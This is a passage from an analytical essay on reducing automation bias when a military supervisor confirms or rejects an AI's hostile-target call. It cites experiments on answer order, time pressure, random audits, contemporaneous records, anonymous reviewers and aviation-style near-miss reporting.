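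The closest match to the supervisor's ninety seconds is *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023), which gave 316 people twenty minutes of logic puzzles about choosing the best medicine for a sick alien. An AI recommended the best medicine 60 per cent of the time, a second-best one 20 per cent and a wrong one 20 per cent. Some people saw the recommendation with the puzzle, and others saw it after answering and could then change their answer. Some also had a timer that suggested a minute for each puzzle, plus twenty seconds to reconsider.

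| | Accuracy score | Seconds per puzzle | Followed the AI when its advice was not the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| No timer, AI's answer first | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| No timer, own answer first | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| Timer, AI's answer first | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| Timer, own answer first | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

Without a timer, the order made no significant difference. With a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first finished 14 seconds sooner and followed poor advice much more often, yet scored about the same, because copying an AI that is usually right is quick and usually gives the right answer. Swaroop and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's answer first is the better trade-off under time pressure. But their score gives equal weight to all mistakes of the same kind, while the supervisor's mistakes differ in seriousness. If she thinks a wrongful strike is four times as bad as a missed attack,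 fewer wrong confirmations may be worth a sixth of her time.

The benefit also depended on the person. In an exploratory analysis, people who often followed bad advice scored 55 per cent on hard puzzles under time pressure when they saw the AI's answer first, and 70 per cent when they answered first. Cautious people were about as accurate either way and were faster when the AI went first. People's behaviour in the first half of the session predicted their behaviour in the second, while personality questionnaires barely did. An armed force could therefore use a simulator to find out which supervisors most need the call hidden.

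Later evidence is mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment, with a sample of 373, in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations caused in judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. That task is closer to the supervisor's than the meal task is, because the evidence is ambiguous and a longer look may not settle it. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people with too little time wrote better essays if they could use a language model from the start, while people with enough time tended to do better if they worked alone first. If this carries over to targeting, hiding the machine's view would work better for a planned strike than for a hurried one.

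Professionals may resent the interruption. *Who Goes First?* (2022) compared the two orders among 19 veterinary radiologists and suggested that AI helps most when it disrupts their thinking least. But seeing the AI's answer does not always save time. In *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, two radiologists took a median of 122 and 103 seconds per case with AI, compared with 107 and 89 without it.

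### When the first reading becomes a position to defend

A recorded first reading is also a commitment, and accountable people tend to defend their commitments. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI in emergency medicine, describes an experiment in which people made an initial decision and then saw an AI's advice. They were more likely to change their minds when they had more time. So a supervisor who records "harmless" after twenty seconds and has seventy seconds left might reject a correct call because she has too little time to reconsider.

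The West Point experiment cannot show how serious this is, because no cadet saw the advice before giving an initial answer. Kahn and colleagues also acknowledge that a cadet who kept her answer may have been confident in it rather than distrustful of the machine.

Letting the supervisor record a probability or "undetermined" could reduce the danger, because she has less to defend than if she enters "hostile". She is also more likely to admit uncertainty before she sees the software's output. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgement by about 16 percentage points in one study, and also made their answers less accurate. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the drop in withheld judgements. So a warning that lives depend on the answer may not restore her willingness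 to say "I don't know" once 87 is on the screen.

Hiding the call also has a practical problem. If the software alerts the supervisor only to trucks it classifies as hostile, the alert reveals the call. The software would have to show her harmless trucks as well, and showing one for every hostile truck would double her workload and tire her sooner.

### Checking the confirmations

People seem to look least carefully when a machine reassures them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on breast scans that AI had marked as normal, 30 seconds on scans it had left unmarked, and 99 seconds on scans that triggered a "safety net". The safety net is triggered when a radiologist judges a scan normal but the AI rates it highly suspicious. Some of the difference in time is sensible,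 since the scans marked as normal were mostly easy. But the system prompted a second look only when a radiologist had disagreed with it.

Military review has a similar gap if it examines only overrides and disasters, because a supervisor who confirms every call will seldom have to explain herself. Reviewing a random sample of confirmations would change that without adding to her work during the ninety seconds.

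The earlier threshold example, in which reviewers discovered only one wrongful strike in ten and the supervisor's threshold fell from 0.60 to 0.44, shows how large the sample might have to be. Suppose auditors now examine three confirmations in ten and always recognise a wrong one. The chance of discovery rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 0.37, and the blame she expects for a wrongful strike rises from 10 to 37. Her threshold becomes

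(60 + 37) / (60 + 37 + 40 + 50) ≈ 0.52.

Auditors would have to examine about 72 per cent of confirmations to bring her back to 0.60. If the force also halves the blame for a mistaken override, examining 30 per cent is enough. It may take fewer resources to stop punishing reasonable overrides than to catch nearly every bad confirmation.

A sample can also reveal faults in the software or the training. If one confirmation in twenty is wrong, a random sample of 20 has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one error, and a sample of 45 has a 90 per cent chance. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes correcting single outputs as they appear from slower oversight that looks for patterns and changes the system. Its medical example includes a senior radiologist who audits decisions. Someone auditing hostile calls might notice that the software keeps misidentifying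 one model of water tanker, an error that no single supervisor sees often enough to recognise as a pattern.

All this assumes that auditors can find out what was in the truck. After a strike, investigators may need to examine the wreckage and talk to the driver's family, and they may never reach the site. Airport security avoids this problem by projecting fictional guns and bombs into X-ray images of real bags, so it knows which ones a screener missed. A simulator could similarly mix false hostile calls with correct ones and count how many of the false ones each supervisor confirms, though planting them in a live weapon system would be unsafe.

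For a planned strike, somebody can check the confirmation before anyone fires. In medicine, two radiologists often read the same breast scan, and researchers have tried replacing one of them with AI. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that when the first reading was wrong, the odds of a second reader reaching the right final decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI rather than a person. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8 per cent against 85.0, because it raised more false alarms. So even when a second reader can correct a machine's mistakes, the pair may be no more accurate than two people. Review can also take considerably more time. In one trial the paper describes, replacing the second radiologist with AI kept cancer detection about level but increased the number of disputed cases that needed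 a further decision by 38 per cent.

Adding people can also weaken the supervisor's sense of responsibility, which is why Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in a decision. A supervisor who knows that an auditor or a second reader will follow her may check less. Auditing a small random sample of her calls probably carries less of this risk than having a colleague look at every one, since she can't count on anyone to correct her.

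### Recording reasons while they are fresh

Auditors need to know what the supervisor saw and thought. A free account written afterwards takes none of her ninety seconds and can include things no form anticipated, such as a driver's odd behaviour. But by then she has taken a position and may know what was in the truck. She has a motive to remember the evidence that supports her, and could do so without meaning to mislead.

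A short record made during the decision is harder to reshape later. The system can log which sources she opened and when, and she can add her first estimate, her final one and a reason for any change, picked from a short list. Auditors can then use the weight of advice, described earlier, to measure how far she moved towards the software's figure. One result means little, since the software may have been right. But if she moves as far towards its wrong figures as towards its correct ones over many simulated trucks, she is probably not checking them.

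Nobody seems to have compared the two kinds of record for decisions to use force, so the case for the short one is inferred from research on commitment. The reports police file when they point a gun are the nearest field example, but they do not show whether the form itself improves judgement. The console should also require the same entries whether the supervisor confirms or rejects, to avoid the reluctance to overrule that appeared in the emissions experiment.

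An auditor also learns little from a list of sources about how well the supervisor used them. In the second of two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. An auditor might take four opened sources as proof of care when they only helped the supervisor convince herself. It would be more useful to ask which source could have changed her mind and whether she looked at it.

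### Reviewers she cannot second-guess

If the supervisor knows that the colonel will read the record first, she can write it to suit him. Lerner and Tetlock's conditions favour a reviewer whose views she can't guess, so a force might draw reviewers by lot from other units after the event and have them judge the record before they learn what was in the truck. Concealing the result matters because people who know an outcome tend to overestimate how easy it was to foresee. It also keeps the review focused on how she decided.

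The evidence for using reviewers whose names and leanings are unknown comes mostly from students justifying opinions to strangers. The arrangement would take no extra time at the console, but reviewers from elsewhere may know little about the road or the enemy's habits. It also seems unfair if nobody can tell what the reviewers want. A force can avoid that by publishing the standard, such as "use the quickest independent source you have time for", while still keeping the reviewer's name and leanings unknown. Even then, the colonel still commands her and may make his opinion plain in conversation.

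### Reports without punishment

Another way to learn about mistakes is confidential reporting, which American aviation has used since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers can report errors to NASA, which removes names before it shares the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates flying, generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

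The scheme followed the crash of a TWA airliner near Washington in 1974, which killed all 92 people aboard. A United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach about six weeks earlier, but United warned only its own pilots. Similarly, a supervisor who nearly fires on a water truck knows how the mistake almost happened, but no investigator will ask her about it. If she could report the near miss safely, other supervisors might learn what made the truck look hostile.

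The difficulty is what to do once she has fired and killed the driver. If the state promised not to punish her, it would show his family that it values her candour more than their claim to justice. States also have a duty to prosecute war crimes, which no reporting scheme can waive. American military aviation deals with a similar conflict by holding two inquiries after a crash. One takes confidential statements to prevent the next accident, while the other gathers evidence that commanders and courts can use. Holding two inquiries after a strike would keep prosecution possible, but the family might never see the most candid account of the death. The fairest line is probably the one aviation draws, with protection for near misses but not for strikes that kill or injure civilians.

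That leaves wrongful strikes as hard to learn from as before. Protecting people who report near misses would also fail if supervisors did not believe in it, and using one report in a disciplinary hearing could be enough to stop a unit from reporting.

### What fits into ninety seconds

The table applies each measure to the truck and to a building that planners have hours to examine.

| Measure | A truck, ninety seconds away | A planned strike, with hours available |
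|---|---|---|
| Own reading first | Possible if the alert does not reveal the call; cost about 14 seconds in the timed puzzles | An analyst reads recent images before seeing the database's label |
| Arguing the other side | One question, such as "What else could it be?" | Someone prepares the case that the building is civilian |
| Second reader | Too slow, unless already at the next console | Reads the evidence without the first reader's conclusion |
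| Recording reasons | Automatic log and two estimates | Sources, their dates and what each could rule out |
| Random audit | Afterwards, and in simulators | Some files before launch, others afterwards |
| Reviewer whose views she can't guess | Drawn by lot afterwards | Drawn by lot once the file is complete |
| Protected report of a near miss | After the shift | After planners withdraw a target |

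The first of Recchia and colleagues' experiments gives some support for arguing the other side. They asked 192 people difficult questions that a language model answered correctly 75 per cent of the time, and gave half the participants the model's arguments for both possible answers. The arguments did not improve accuracy overall, but they did when the model was wrong. Likewise, a planner who reads the best case that a naval building is now a school may notice the football pitch, but the supervisor has no time to read two arguments about the truck.

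Her best protection in the moment is a check so quick that she has no reason to skip it. AI Watchdog cites five experiments in which explanations reduced overreliance on AI only when checking an answer took less effort than working it out. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* found that partial explanations, which leave people to work out the rest, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full explanations reduced it more. Making a supervisor work harder therefore does not guarantee better judgement. The base could put the liaison officer's delivery list beside the video, or have the system ring him as soon as it detects a truck, so that she is already on the line to him while she forms her first view.

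Someone has to arrange all of this beforehand. Standing rules can specify which source the supervisor should consult at each distance, what she should do if nobody answers, and that a documented override will not count against her. But Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures may also instruct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, in which case the fault lies with the officers who wrote them and no review of the supervisor will find it.

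Hours of planning time may not help staff who are used to working in minutes. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people alternated between puzzles with and without a timer. After working with the timer, they stayed about as fast without it. A planner who has spent a month on hurried strikes may need a rule that makes her slow down, such as having to write her own reading of the images before she can open the software's recommendation.
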